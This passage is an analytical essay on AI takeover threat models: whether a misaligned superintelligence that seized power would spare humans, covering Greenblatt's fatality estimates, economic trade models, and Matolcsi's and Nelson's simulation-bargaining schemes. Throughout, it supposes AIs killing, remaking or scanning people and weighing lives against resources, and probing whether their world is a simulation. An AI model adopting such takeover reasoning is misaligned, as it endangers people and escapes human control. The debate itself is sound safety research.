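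Yudkowsky lists about ten accidents of human history that made us kind, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict one another. An AI would have a different history, so he doubts it would be kind. Christiano thinks the list supports the opposite conclusion, because if so many separate things can each produce some kindness, other minds will probably have a few of them, or others that we haven't thought of. For example, AI systems learn to imitate people, who are often kind, and developers reward them for appearing kind.

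Christiano finds one argument for pessimism compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness were a serious liability in many training situations, training would eventually remove it. But he doubts that a tiny amount of kindness would be much of a liability in most training.

A single example is weak evidence about minds in general. Soares summarized the inference as starting from roughly even odds that another kind of mind would care as humans do. Differences between humans and AIs might then lower the probability to 10 percent, but hardly to 0.1 percent. This seems about right if slight caring is one simple trait that a mind either has or lacks, but Soares's main reply is that it is not.

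### Ways to satisfy a preference

Soares doubts that humans have the trait Christiano describes. He expects that if we met a young alien species and could grant its wishes, leave it alone to mature, or teach it the meaning of friendship, we would teach it friendship. Human concern for weaker beings includes a desire to improve them, and an AI's concern might include a desire to improve us in ways we would hate. His prediction also counts against the zoo hypothesis, because it implies that humans would be unable to leave a younger species alone.

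He adds that there are many ways to satisfy someone's preferences, and most do not leave that person alive and well. An AI might devote a trillionth of its resources to granting wishes, and only the people who wished most carefully would survive. It is also unclear what such an AI should do for a baby, whose present wishes do not include growing up.

Yudkowsky and Soares give more examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI might govern humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might care about nearly all animals equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous ones. It might copy everyone's brain into a simulated world and leave the copies alone, letting the first person to master the simulation become its permanent dictator. They offer these as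 illustrations, not predictions. They think an AI's small preferences would not stay separate from its other preferences, just as people who want to preserve nature might still edit out the parasites that eat animals alive.

Listing bad outcomes does not show that they are likely. Most babysitters manage to "look after the children", even though there are hundreds of ways to misunderstand that instruction. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that babysitters share nearly all of our values and an AI might share very few. How much this difference matters depends on whether many kinds of minds would come to respect what others want, or whether that motive is particular to humans and only one of millions of possibilities. Soares named this question as a likely source of his disagreement with Christiano.

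Christiano answered that when ordinary people want to help someone and learn that the person strongly dislikes the help, they try something else. They do not need a complete theory of what the person would want after ideal reflection. Humans, unlike cows, can also say what they want, and "do not kill us" is an easy request to interpret. Soares replied that he was more worried about a series of steps that people would accept one by one, but that would lead to an outcome they would never have agreed to.

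A misaligned AI that kept people alive but warped them would be a real danger, but a different one from extinction. Soares acknowledged that the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting this outcome rather than extinction. He gave it a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, which is still very far from Christiano's view.

Another participant in the exchange thought that an AI might stop caring about existing beings after reflection. People once felt obliged to please the spirits they believed made their crops grow. They stopped because they came to think the spirits were not real, not because they had become crueller. A superintelligence might similarly conclude that "what humans want" is a confused idea, or that it has no reason to favour the people who happen to exist over better ones it could create. Christiano replied that most humans would not replace all living people with improved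 ones, however long they thought about it. That may be true of humans, but an AI might reach a different conclusion.

A simpler motive could avoid some of these difficulties. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that AIs trained on human culture might respect the boundaries of other beings without caring about humans in particular. Such an AI would not create humans if there were none, but it would avoid violating the boundaries of those who already exist. This resembles non-interference in the zoo hypothesis. The AI would need to know what belongs to humans, but it would not have to interpret their wishes. However, on a shared planet it would also have to treat air and climate as belonging to them, or its factories could kill them without crossing any boundary it recognized.

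### Greenblatt's estimates

In September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave numerical estimates relevant to this dispute in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. The estimates assume that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power and don't address how likely that is. "Death" includes changing people without their consent into very different people, and copying their minds if they would object on reflection. "Extinction" means that the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years.

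Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks it would use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Preserving Earth itself would take more resources than moving people into shelters, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as software might take about a trillionth.

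Greenblatt then estimates that AIs are about 85 percent likely to have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they care or because someone else would reward them for it. He also estimates about a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of about 70 percent that a small motive exists and is enough. He raises this slightly because the motive might be large, and because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

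He adds two other ways people could die. AIs might want to kill or remake them, perhaps because training gave the AIs odd preferences about humans, or they might kill people to win or keep power. The figures for deaths in the takeover itself apply only if industrial expansion does not kill everyone.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Deaths more broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
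| AIs that want to kill or remake people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die on average |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

The total follows from the rows above it. If extinction has a 25 percent chance, and an average of 35 percent of people die otherwise, the expected death toll is about half of all people.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 85 percent. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepts the structure of the argument but puts the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If the chance were 12 percent, and slight caring were enough to save people as often as Greenblatt thinks, it would save them in only about one takeover in ten. Greenblatt has also lowered his own estimate of the chance that misaligned AIs would kill more than 99 percent of people, from 50 percent in an earlier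 comment on Soares's essay to about 20 percent. These estimates are not measurements, but they are useful for showing where people disagree.

### When a small motive is too small

Greenblatt describes three situations in which an AI that cared slightly about humans would still not spare them. In one, the AI is impatient. If it valued everything 1 percent less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.08 percent of everything it wanted by waiting a month. That is more than 800,000 times a billionth, so an AI willing to give up only a billionth for people would let them die rather than wait. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would also have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept a deal from humans.

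Several AIs might be racing one another, in which case a month's delay would matter little if they all paused, but would set back an AI that paused alone. If their industries doubled every month, that AI would end up half the size of a rival that kept going. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, so coordination between them might matter more to human survival than how much any one of them cared about humans.

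An AI that cares slightly about humans might still never get round to sparing them. Human organizations are bad at pursuing very minor goals that take very few resources and are unrelated to their main work. Greenblatt thinks a superintelligence managing a huge industrial expansion could do better, since it could attend to many small things at once.

In the discussion of his notes, he explained how the AI might keep the delay short. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then move everyone into them and continue expanding. This would keep people alive but destroy nearly everything they had lived among. Leaving Earth intact and growing mainly in space would take longer, though he expected the delay to be less than three years and probably less than one.

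### A share of the universe or a number of stars

Another critic objects that an AI that cares slightly about humans would not necessarily spend a small share of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than making apples 1 percent of their fruit purchases. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still always choose an extra galaxy over humanity.

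The commenter who doubts the 85 percent gives an example of how this could happen. Imagine an AI that loses one unit of value for each human it kills and gains 1,000 units for each star it uses. It would lose as much value by killing 8 billion people as by losing 8 million stars, so it would give up the Solar System to save them. But if it could reach 4 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, 8 million stars would be only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the total. Keeping people only as software would take a trillionth of the total by Greenblatt's figure, which is 400 million stars. This AI would therefore let everyone die, although most people would say that it cared about them quite a lot.

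Greenblatt replied that he uses "small motive" to mean a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large the total. He thinks this is a natural way to care, since even fairly utilitarian humans probably would not kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. His critic accepts that humans often behave this way but doubts that AIs trained by reinforcement learning would.

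The reply makes Greenblatt's argument consistent but makes the 85 percent harder to defend. Any fondness for people that an AI picks up from human writing also has to grow with the AI's wealth, or take the form of a rule against killing that the AI does not weigh against stars at all. Respect for boundaries might work like such a rule, which gives it an advantage over a simple preference for having humans around.

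If an AI's slight preferences can determine what happens to Earth, harmful ones matter too. An AI with a slight wish to turn Earth into a data centre, or to make it as beautiful as possible by its own standards, could act on that wish with as few resources as it would need to preserve us. Greenblatt partly accounts for this in his estimate of a 4 percent chance of extinction from AIs that want to kill or remake people. He also points out that an AI could do something strange with the planet and still keep people alive elsewhere.

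### All or nothing

Several people accept that some humans might survive an AI takeover but doubt that it would kill an intermediate share. In the discussion of Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, a commenter called Linch said that death rates below 5 percent or above 95 percent were more plausible than 35 percent, even in a very violent takeover.

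In 2026, another critic of Greenblatt's estimates compared AI takeovers to airliner accidents, which usually kill nobody but kill everyone on board in about half of the cases where anyone dies. The critic reasoned that people who saw the oceans heating up would fight back, and would either win early or give the AI a reason to kill them all. Hospitals, armies and power grids would also keep deaths low until they failed, after which deaths would rise very quickly.

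This need not change Greenblatt's average, because even odds of nobody dying and everybody dying also average 50 percent. But it would change the chance of extinction. About half of the deaths in his estimate come from cases where some people survive. If the AI usually went on to kill the survivors in those cases, the chance of extinction would be closer to 50 percent than to 25.

The critic's own estimate is much higher, at about 89 percent of people killed on average in a takeover. The critic gives a 29 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a few people in something like a zoo, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. The 89 percent figure seems to come from counting only the first two groups as takeovers. But Christiano and Greenblatt think a slightly caring AI might carry out a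 takeover that killed hardly anyone, so excluding the third group would mean assuming an answer to the main question of whether such an AI would spare humans.

### Replies from 2026

The philosopher William MacAskill gave one of the most optimistic replies in May 2026, in the discussion of Hutchinson's essay. He thinks the human species has perhaps an 80 percent chance, or more, of continuing past 2100 if AIs disempower humanity. He estimates that present civilization needs one part in 10 trillion of the Solar System's resources, and that the species could survive on a tiny fraction of that. AIs could take power without killing everyone, and afterwards it would be enough for a small fraction of them to have a slight reason to keep some people alive, such as concern, nostalgia, a promise they had made or an interest in experimenting on humans.

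MacAskill's 80 percent figure is for the survival of the species, which could continue even if billions of people died. A few thousand people in a habitat would be enough, though few of us would call it a reserve if the AIs kept them for experiments. His estimate of what the AIs would give up by sparing humans also leaves out delay, which Greenblatt expects to be the main loss.

In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence might well cause human extinction, but does not share their near-certainty. He thinks developers might be able to make a superintelligence humble, cautious and willing to act together with others. A cautious AI would have a reason to spare people even if it did not care much about them, because killing them would be hard to undo and the AI might be wrong about their value. This hope depends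 on developers giving the AI the right character, so it has little bearing on a misaligned AI that has already taken power.

MacAskill's argument does not need every AI to care, so it seems to avoid the problem with the zoo hypothesis. One sympathetic AI among thousands could shelter humanity with resources that the others would hardly miss. But the others would still have to leave that shelter alone, and Greenblatt warns that if even some AIs wanted to expand rapidly, they would do so unless the rest agreed to prevent it or fought them. A sympathetic AI would therefore need enough power, or enough cooperation from the others, to protect the people it sheltered. A billionth of the universe's resources might not be enough to defend them, even though it would be plenty to feed them.

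## Trade, simulation and bargaining as reasons to spare humans

An AI that did not care about people might still keep them alive if it gained by doing so. It might want something people produce, or expect someone else to reward it for sparing them.

### Comparative advantage and the horse

The economic principle of comparative advantage holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that both like hotdogs.

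| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Suppose each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 Sylvanian hotdogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Sylvania is slower at making both, but less so with hotdogs, so both countries save time when Sylvania makes more of the hotdogs and Freedonia more of the buns.

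The principle only compares trading with leaving each other alone, so it does not show that a superintelligence would trade with humans, though some people infer this from it. Freedonia saves one hour by trading, but if it could save two by seizing Sylvania's fields, it would do better without the Sylvanians. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who did not necessarily stand to gain more from Native Americans' labour than from their land.

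Even if nobody takes anything by force, the weaker party may not earn enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives the example of horses after the arrival of the car. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still do useful work, but their owners could charge no more for a job than truck owners would, which often didn't cover the cost of hay.

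Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers the same possibility for humans. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task a human can. Suppose an AI could do a person's daily work with a tenth of a kilowatt-hour of electricity, and that building more AIs was cheap. Nobody would pay the person much more than the price of that electricity for a day's work. A human body running at 100 watts uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day.

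*AGI will not make labor worthless* gives three reasons to expect humans to do better than horses. Engines could replace horses completely, but AIs are not perfect substitutes for people. People, unlike horses, can use new technology to become more productive. And people own the AIs, so they will spend some of the profits on things that other people make. The third reason fails if AIs have taken power, and the second helps only if a person with the new tools is worth more than an AI with the same tools. When a commenter objected that guaranteed work might not provide enough to eat, the author agreed.

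### Thompson's acquisitive superintelligence

The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic. His *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants as much as it can get. In his example, the AI makes paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. If a government can punish theft at an acceptable cost, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then removes this protection and asks what else might restrain the AI.

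He first supposes that there are several superintelligences, each of which can take whatever it likes in its own area but not in its rivals'. If the local AI takes everything, people move to a rival and take their productive capacity with them. Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything once, *s* what it gets in each later period after people have left, and *T* what it gets in every period if it takes little enough that they stay. With a discount factor δ for each period, restraint is the better policy if

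δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*).

For example, if *S* is 10, *T* is 4 and *s* is 1, the AI holds back as long as it values the next period at least two thirds as much as this one. The model assumes that the rival will take less from the newcomers than the AI they fled would have. Thompson suggests that the rival might need less zinc or be kinder, but nothing in the model makes the rival take less.

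In the next case, people have nowhere to go. Thompson applies the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in the ruled. If the AI takes everything, people have no reason to produce much in future, so the AI's later income falls from *T* to *s*, just as it did when they fled. Under the same condition as before, the AI taxes people instead of robbing them. It might bind itself to a fixed tax rate to encourage them to produce more. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

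In the last case, the AI has only one chance to deal with people, perhaps because many AIs have a weak claim to the same zinc. Thompson borrows the solution from traders who faced bandits in late precolonial west central Africa. People produce only what they need to survive, so there is nothing worth stealing. An AI that wants more zinc has to pay for it in advance. It will pay if the later delivery, discounted for the delay, is worth at least as much to it as ignoring people. If the zinc is worth 5 to the AI and the next-best use of its effort is worth 3, it has to value later delivery at 60 percent or more of immediate delivery.

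Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that humans cannot punish or escape and that cares little about the future. He accepts that an AI that does care about the future might still enslave people, but argues that it would feed them, educate them and treat their illnesses if that made them more productive.

### When human output is not worth having

All of Thompson's protections require human output to stay worth more to the AI than any other use of the same land and energy. In the model, the AI's income falls after it robs people because they produce less. The model does not let the AI replace them with machines.

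Suppose it did, and that machines on the same land would yield 40 in each period after a first period spent building them. With δ at two thirds, taxing people forever is worth 12 to the AI, and replacing them is worth 80. Replacement is better for the AI whenever δ is above 0.1. Patience protects people in Thompson's model, but here it works against them, because a patient AI is more willing to wait for the machines.

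Thompson defends the premise with comparative advantage. An AI might be better than humans at making zinc but have more valuable uses for its computing power, such as designing spacecraft, so it would leave zinc production to humans. This is plausible for the first few years after a takeover, when computing power is scarce and the AI may depend on people to run power stations and mines. It is much less plausible once the AI can build robots and chips with fewer resources than it takes to keep people alive.

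He also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for instance by polluting. People might bribe it to stop, and they would be willing to pay more as the harm grew. But greater harm would not increase their ability to pay, and a self-sufficient AI may want nothing they have.

### An AI that might be in a simulation

If people have nothing to offer an AI, someone else might reward it for sparing them. In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested on a mailing list that humans could arrange this in advance. He imagined a rogue AI that would destroy humanity to turn Earth into a computer for some huge calculation. Nelson promised that if humanity built a friendly AI instead, he would ask it to run a copy of the rogue one in a simulated world. He would let the copy finish its calculation if it spared the simulated humans, and switch it off if it tried to destroy them. A real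 rogue AI that had read this promise could not be sure whether it was the copy, so it might spare humanity.

Nelson's blog, which also carries *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), has a more general "Open Promise". After building a friendly AI, people would ask it which promise would have done the most good, then act as though they had made that one. They would use at most a hundred-thousandth of their resources to fulfill it. Nelson thought the plan would probably fail but might still be worth trying, since even reducing the risk of human destruction from 50 percent to 49.9995 percent could justify using so few resources.

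The philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar situation in 2004, in which Dr. Evil learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender because he cannot tell which of the two he is, though Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "anthropic capture" for when an AI behaves well because it might be in a simulation and wants to please whoever runs it.

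*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) gives the most detailed version. Suppose humans, or a species like them, build an aligned superintelligence and settle a large part of the universe. They then simulate many societies that are about to build AGI, and watch what a misaligned AI does when it takes over one of them.

To earn the reward, the AI must prevent the creation of other dangerous AIs and otherwise leave people alone. It must also change its own code so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or if it tries to find out before changing its code whether its world is real, it gets at most a server to run on.

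The order of these steps matters because a real AI would eventually become confident that it was real. As it spread through space, it would think it less and less likely that anyone would simulate so large a world. By then, it would already have committed to leaving Earth alone.

### Two simulated AIs for every real one

In the debate that followed, Matolcsi gave a simple example of how such an AI should estimate the chance that its world is a simulation. In the example, evolved life keeps control of its AI half the time, and each civilization that does so runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. Each real AI that takes over is therefore matched by one successful civilization and two simulated AIs. A newly powerful AI that cannot tell which of the three AIs it is should assign a probability of two thirds to being in a simulation.

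An AI that spares humanity loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is in a simulation. If it puts the chance of being in a simulation at two in three, its expected gain is 10 × 2/3 − 1 × 1/3, or about 6.3 planets. Sparing people would be worthwhile as long as it put that chance above one in eleven. This is a case of the stronger-observer argument from game theory, with the simulators as the observer.

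An AI that only wants as many planets as possible does not care how its reward is divided among simulations. One simulation in which it received 20 planets would have the same effect as two in which it received ten each. Matolcsi still favours running many, because an AI that reasons less consistently might be impressed by the sheer number of simulations.

He thinks humans could get more from an AI that wants only to survive, because it would have little use for a universe if it could get guaranteed protection. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a new AI aligned with humanity, and the new AI could include a safeguard to protect the old one. If it merely spared people, it would have a 50 percent chance of surviving, and if it harmed them unnecessarily, at most 25 percent.

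### What the successful worlds would have to pay

Sparing humanity may set an AI back more by delaying its expansion, as in Greenblatt's estimates, than by denying it one planet. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year. If other civilizations are also expanding towards us, he estimates that the AI would lose at most one part in 100 million for each year of delay.

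Let *w* be the chance that a civilization like ours keeps control of its AI, and let κ be the share of the reachable universe that an AI loses by sparing people. If each successful civilization pays out a total share σ to simulated AIs, sparing people is worthwhile for the AI when

*w*σ > (1 − *w*)κ.

The table shows how large σ would have to be. The second column uses Matolcsi's upper limit for a year's delay, and the third uses a month's delay with no rival civilizations.

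| Chance that a civilization keeps control | Share it must pay for a year's delay | Share it must pay for a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 60 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 600 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | Nearly everything | 1 in 600 |

Successful worlds would therefore have enough resources for the plan unless they are extremely rare, and Soares thinks they may be. A person who gives humanity a 20 percent chance of success is expressing uncertainty about how hard the problem is. This does not mean that 20 percent of worlds that start from our present position succeed, because the outcome may already be almost settled. Soares gave the example of a world that needs 75 lucky coin tosses in a row to survive. The odds against this are about 4 × 10²² to 1, and he calculated that the few survivors could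 hardly obtain a single star for the others even if they gave up all their matter.

Matolcsi replies that the worlds that succeed only need to be similar enough to ours that our interest in the plan is evidence of theirs, so one could start counting from 200 years ago rather than from today. A civilization that had spent those two centuries learning to cooperate might have a much better chance than ours. This answer is reasonable if the difficulty lies in human politics, but less so if building an aligned superintelligence is nearly impossible for any species.

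### Whether the AI would believe it

Soares's essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* argues against several hopes of this kind, including the hope that people could train an AI in a series of simulations until it was never sure that it had reached the real world. Soares replies that the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation we could build, and that an AI could check whether it had that power by solving problems that require it. Matolcsi agrees that we could not fool a superintelligence with present technology, but the simulators he has in mind would control many galaxies and would only need to fool an AI that had just taken power. If computer simulations were not convincing enough, they could let life evolve on a real planet surrounded by fake stars.

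The two also disagreed about what an AI should infer from the details of its world. Soares argued that simulators could invent exponentially more kinds of young AI than they had the resources to run, so an AI of any particular kind should be almost certain that physics, rather than a simulator, had produced it. Matolcsi answered that an AI should find such details, like its creator's name, just as surprising in the real world as in a simulation, so they should leave the two-thirds estimate unchanged. They could not settle the matter, and Matolcsi proposed a $100 bet on what a panel of judges would decide.

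The disagreement depends on how well the simulators can copy the range of AIs that real civilizations produce. If the copies are accurate, the kind of AI doesn't affect the odds that it is simulated, as Matolcsi says. If the simulators run many AIs that could never arise in reality, an AI of a realistic kind has some evidence that it is not simulated. Letting life evolve on real planets would make the copies more accurate, though Soares doubts that anyone could match the real distribution without starting from the Big Bang.

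An AI might also ignore the argument. Nelson's *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* observes that humans never change their behaviour because of simulation arguments, and that the reasons for this might apply to other powerful minds. His earlier list, from 2007, includes an AI programmed to assume that its world is real, and an AI that destroys humanity before it thinks about simulations. Matolcsi doubts that an AI with so little interest in abstract arguments could take over, but admits that some people who are very shrewd in politics would never take such an argument seriously.

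### AIs that care only about the real world

Another AI on Nelson's 2007 list has goals that explicitly concern things outside any simulation. An AI that wants real paperclips, for example, gains nothing from simulated ones. It might reason that if its world is simulated, nothing it does will affect the number of real paperclips, so it may as well act as though its world is real and use Earth's matter. Matolcsi's version of the plan avoids this problem by offering real planets as a reward, so an AI in a simulation can increase the number of real paperclips, but only by sparing the simulated humans.

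Rewarding the AI is harder if its goal concerns the people in its own world. If training has left it wanting to rule or remake the humans around it, the simulators could not let it do so without wronging those people, and the AI might lose interest if they turned out to be actors. Matolcsi would try to negotiate a substitute, such as offering an AI that loved fox-hunting 30 planets of robot foxes instead of ten planets of real ones. He accepts that some AIs might want things so terrible that no acceptable offer would satisfy them.

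Another gap arises because he would not, for ethical reasons, create a being that could never be glad to exist. An AI that found its life a constant misery could infer that no such simulator had made it, and that it was free to kill everyone.

Nelson's original promise also relied on a threat to switch the AI off. Soares argues that a sufficiently rational agent ignores threats as a matter of policy, because giving in encourages others to make more. Matolcsi agrees and tries to offer only rewards, so even an AI that refuses gets a server. But under his plan, an AI that wants only to survive still faces a real chance of being switched off. Whether that is a threat depends on whether the AI compares it with survival or with never having existed.

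### Rival simulators

Soares sees no reason why simulators would reward an AI for being kind to humans. They might prefer one that achieves its own goals efficiently, or one that makes corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that an AI would ask who had a motive to simulate Earth just before superintelligence arrived, and that the most obvious candidates would be Earth's descendants.

But those descendants might be AIs. A commenter on Matolcsi's post suggests that an AI that has conquered the universe could simulate its own early years to reassure its earlier self that it could safely ignore humans. If humanity's chance of winning had been small, the AI would have far more resources for this across all possible worlds than humans would.

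To defeat the argument, rival simulations would have to reward ruthlessness, as the hostile observers do in the "many gods" objection. Outnumbering the human simulations is not enough. Suppose that, for every real AI, humans run two simulations that reward mercy with ten planets, and an AI runs a thousand that give no reward for either choice. The young AI is almost certainly in one of the thousand, but its choice makes no difference there. Across the other three cases, it stands to gain 20 planets in total by sparing people and to lose one.

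The commenter doubted that such a contest would be necessary. If one side is almost sure to win a fight over a pie, the two sides may agree to give the weaker one a small slice, roughly in proportion to its chance of winning. Simulations would not change the size of the slice. Humanity's slice might be enough to preserve humanity for a billion years or only for one, depending on how likely humans had been to keep control.

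### Trade between worlds that never meet

Matolcsi considers his plan essentially the same as acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate cooperate by predicting one another. Humans who keep control of their world give some planets to the kinds of AI that won in other worlds. An AI that wins leaves Earth alone because it predicts that humans would give planets only to AIs that spare it. Both sides can gain because their values differ: an AI may want paperclips equally in every world, while many people would gladly give up ten distant planets to save everyone on Earth in another world.

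An AI that cares only about its own world has a reason to spare people only while it might be in the world where the reward is given. Once it knows that its world is real, it has no reason to make this trade, because the reward is given elsewhere. The simulations therefore matter for such an AI, as does Matolcsi's demand that it commit before investigating.

Soares's main objection is that rational agents do not cooperate out of friendliness. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. A clever player cooperates if that makes the other more likely to cooperate. It betrays a rock labelled "cooperate", because the rock will not respond to anything the player does. Humans are like the rock if they release an AI because it seems trustworthy, when they cannot tell whether it will keep its side of a bargain.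 Soares adds that people who understood an AI well enough to verify that it would keep its promise could probably build an aligned one instead.

This objection is strong against a bargain with the AI that people are about to release, but weaker against offers from successful worlds, where a superintelligence could help to work out which AIs would have spared humans. Matolcsi also agrees with Soares that no such deal could secure half the universe for humans, since the successful worlds would have to give more than they received. He asks for one planet because those worlds can easily give ten in exchange.

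Soares also pointed out that different AIs would want different things, so survivors might not know whether to pay in paperclips or in giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi thinks they could find out by simulating how such AIs arise. If there were 100 equally common goals, the survivors would spend a hundredth of their payments on each. But each goal would belong to only a hundredth of the AIs that had spared people, so every AI would still receive enough.

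### Who would keep the promise

Matolcsi has publicly pledged to devote resources to such simulations if he lives to see a good future. He worries that he will feel differently after a million years of safety, when ten planets might seem too much to give for people in a world he will never see. A commenter on his post compares his pledge to a child's promise to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thinks an adult might well keep a solemn promise to spend one part in 100 million of a fortune that way.

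The AI would not know whether people would keep their promise. If it thought the chance was even, the offer's expected value would be halved, and people could make up for this by offering twice as much. Doubt is therefore a serious problem only if the AI is nearly certain that nobody will keep the promise.

Future people might also have moral reasons to refuse. A strict utilitarian would see the trade as giving up ten planets of happy people to save one. Soares guesses that one large universe could be more than twice as good as two small ones, which would make even an equal exchange a loss. Matolcsi replies that not everyone has to agree, because a few people could make the trade with their own resources if the rest let them.

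The plan offers people little protection during the takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to how many people the AI killed, but losing a few planets would hardly matter to an AI that needed to strike quickly to gain control of a universe. It might leave Papua New Guinea alone and still use nuclear weapons against the United States.

### Selling people to aliens

Soares finds it simpler to imagine that the buyers are aliens in our own universe. An AI that had killed everyone might keep scans of human brains in case it later met a civilization willing to trade for them. Kind aliens might revive the people in the scans and give them somewhere to live. The AI would not need to consider whether it is in a simulation, and the aliens could give it something in return directly.

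However, they might take a long time to arrive. Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding civilization is probably at least 100 million light years away, because otherwise Earth would probably already belong to somebody. Even if both sides spread at close to the speed of light, they would not meet for about 50 million years. An AI that discounted future gains by one millionth per year would value a planet received then at about 2 × 10⁻²² of a planet received now. Only an extremely patient AI would expect much from the sale, though a less patient one might still keep the scans if they took up little enough room.

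An AI that could sell scans of people would have much less reason to keep the people alive. A scan does not need air, food or a planet at a comfortable temperature, and it cannot build a rival AI. The AI could store everyone's scan, use Earth as a factory and still have something to sell. It might also sell copies to several buyers, some of whom could want them for reasons people would find horrifying. Soares expects these sales to be more common than any of the more elaborate bargains, and thinks it fair to describe the result as the AI killing everyone.

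Buyers who cared about living bodies could change this by offering more for them. Matolcsi would give an AI ten planets for leaving people alive and free on Earth, but only two for scanning everyone and running the copies in a virtual world. If leaving people alive slowed an AI's expansion enough to lose it millions of galaxies' worth of planets, the extra eight planets would not be enough, and buyers would have to offer more the longer the delay. Someone who regards a running copy as the same person has little reason to offer the extra planets, while someone who thinks the original person has died would find the scanning deal almost worthless.

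### A message to the AI

Nelson's promise can influence an AI only if the AI learns of it. Matolcsi says he wrote mainly to give a future AI evidence that some humans really would reward it. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) addresses the AI directly and gives around 40 arguments for sparing humanity. Turchin wrote it mainly for a "Young AI", one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He advises this AI not to read his section on "philosophical landmines", problems that might halt it forever, until it has agreed to cooperate.

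Turchin does not expect any single argument to be decisive. He argues that the AI would gain little from killing people, estimating the value of their atoms to it at less than one part in 100 billion. Even a small chance that someone is testing the AI, or that it will need humans later, could therefore be enough reason to spare them. He asks for only a millionth of the AI's resources, which would still give humanity 100,000 stars in a galaxy of 100 billion.

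Turchin also answers the objection that some unseen power might reward the AI for killing humans. He argues that the AI should wait while it is uncertain, because it can still kill people later but cannot reverse the decision once it has killed them. This is a good reason to avoid destroying anything irreplaceable. But it protects people only as long as the AI remains uncertain, and an AI could keep most of its options open by storing brain scans. One of Turchin's last requests is that if the AI does kill us, it should do so reversibly.

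He estimates that publishing the message raises humanity's chance of survival by on the order of 1 percent. That seems high, because an AI clever enough to take over the world could probably think of most of the 40 arguments itself. It would find it harder to predict what people would do if they kept control, so it might learn more from a sincere promise of compensation than from another argument. But it would also know that the people making the promise were afraid of it, and so might doubt their sincerity.

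## How humans and present AI systems treat weaker parties

Evidence about how a superintelligence would treat a weaker species is indirect, because nobody has seen one make that decision. It includes humans' long history of power over weaker peoples and animals, and early tests of what AI systems do when a weaker party is in their way.

### Leaving isolated peoples alone

The closest human counterpart to the zoo hypothesis is the policy of not contacting isolated Indigenous peoples. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 such peoples and groups in ten countries. About 95 percent live in the Amazon, and 124 are in Brazil. Unlike the animals in Ball's perfect zoo, these peoples know that outsiders exist. Many keep away because of earlier invasions, and some mark their hunting paths with crossed spears to warn people off.

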